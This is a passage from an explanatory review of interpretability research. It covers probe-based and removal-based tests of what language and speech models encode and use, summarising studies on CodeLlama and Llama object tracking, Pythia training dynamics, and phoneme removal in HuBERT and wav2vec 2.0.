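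Their broader conclusion is less dependent on the probes, because they also tested it on the models' ordinary behaviour. If a model marks the object as removed without regard to the box, it should drop that object from every box. They wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which this would produce a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models wrongly dropped the object, and how often editing the object's name in the best layer repaired the mistake:

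| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: dropped | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: dropped | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names a box that doesn't contain the object | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The object is removed and later put into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The case with two objects of the same kind is the clearest. "Remove the hat from Box 0" makes little sense when the hat is in Box 3, so a model that drops the hat may be following the writer's likely intent. But if two boxes each hold a pill, removing one pill should leave the other. The larger model made far fewer of these mistakes. It made almost none when an object returned, so its 50% repair rate in that case comes from only a handful of texts.

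### Adding a probe's direction during training

The box number is an example of information that a probe can read but the model apparently doesn't use. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined how common this is during training, using six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight points in their training and four kinds of task. By step 1,000 of 143,000, linear probes could already separate each task's two classes almost perfectly. At that point, the larger models' own answers were barely better than chance, and they improved much later.

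To test whether models use the information, Xun added the probe's direction to the vectors instead of removing it. As in amnesic probing, Xun used random directions for comparison, here with the same length as the added one. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect on the answer was within two standard deviations of the random directions' effects. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the answer shifted the wrong way.

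These results are a reason not to infer use from probe accuracy, but they provide little evidence about what removal would do, because a model may rely on a component that is already present and yet respond weakly when more of it is added. For the two largest models, the typical effect of a random direction was larger than any effect of the probe's direction in the study, so the test could have missed small effects.

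Xun also had to assume that the probes had found the variable itself. Their near-perfect scores so early in training may come from surface features of the prompts. The lack of effect would then apply only to the probe's direction, and the model might still use the variable in another form. A repeat with two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, supported the same conclusion, but the evidence was weak by the study's preset criteria.

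### Words and sounds in speech models

In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) used removal to test what a model encodes rather than what it uses. They studied HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which learn from recorded speech without transcripts. A probe can identify words from these models' vectors, but it might do so only by recognising phonemes, the individual sounds in a word. Huo and Dunbar therefore estimated the average vector for each phoneme and subtracted it wherever that phoneme occurred.

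In layers 3 to 11 of HuBERT, this lowered a linear probe's accuracy on phonemes from 75–87% to 27–29%. The majority baseline was 11.6%, so some phoneme information remained. Huo and Dunbar attribute this to leaving single-phoneme words out of the averages, which they did to avoid deleting the words themselves. When they included those words, accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10.

In the layer that feeds HuBERT's first Transformer layer, removal instead raised the probe's accuracy from 46% to 78%. An edit that uses the correct labels can encode those labels in the vectors. If the estimated average for a phoneme is slightly wrong, subtracting it shifts all of that phoneme's vectors by the same small amount, and a probe may detect the shift. Amnesic probing would face the same risk if an experimenter used the correct labels to choose each edit, so this kind of removal also needs a new probe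 to check it.

After Huo and Dunbar subtracted the phoneme averages from the vectors, a probe still identified words with just over 90% accuracy in the best layers of both models. Subtracting averages for sequences of three phonemes lowered accuracy more, but on longer words it remained well above what the sequence alone would allow. Huo and Dunbar conclude that the later layers encode words partly independently of the sounds at each moment.

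Removing too much would not undermine this conclusion, since it would only make words harder to identify. Leftover phoneme information is the greater concern. Huo and Dunbar point out that the amount left over was nearly the same across the middle layers, while accuracy on words varied widely, so the two probes were probably relying on different information.

Removing phonemes also helped a program that sorts stretches of speech into groups by word. With the standard settings, the average difference in pronunciation within a group fell from 0.508 to 0.463, where 0 means identical. Removing three-phoneme sequences raised it to 0.556. Both this program and the word probe use the edited vectors outside the model. To learn whether HuBERT itself uses phonemes, an experimenter would have to pass the edited vectors through its remaining layers and measure how well it predicts hidden stretches of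 speech.
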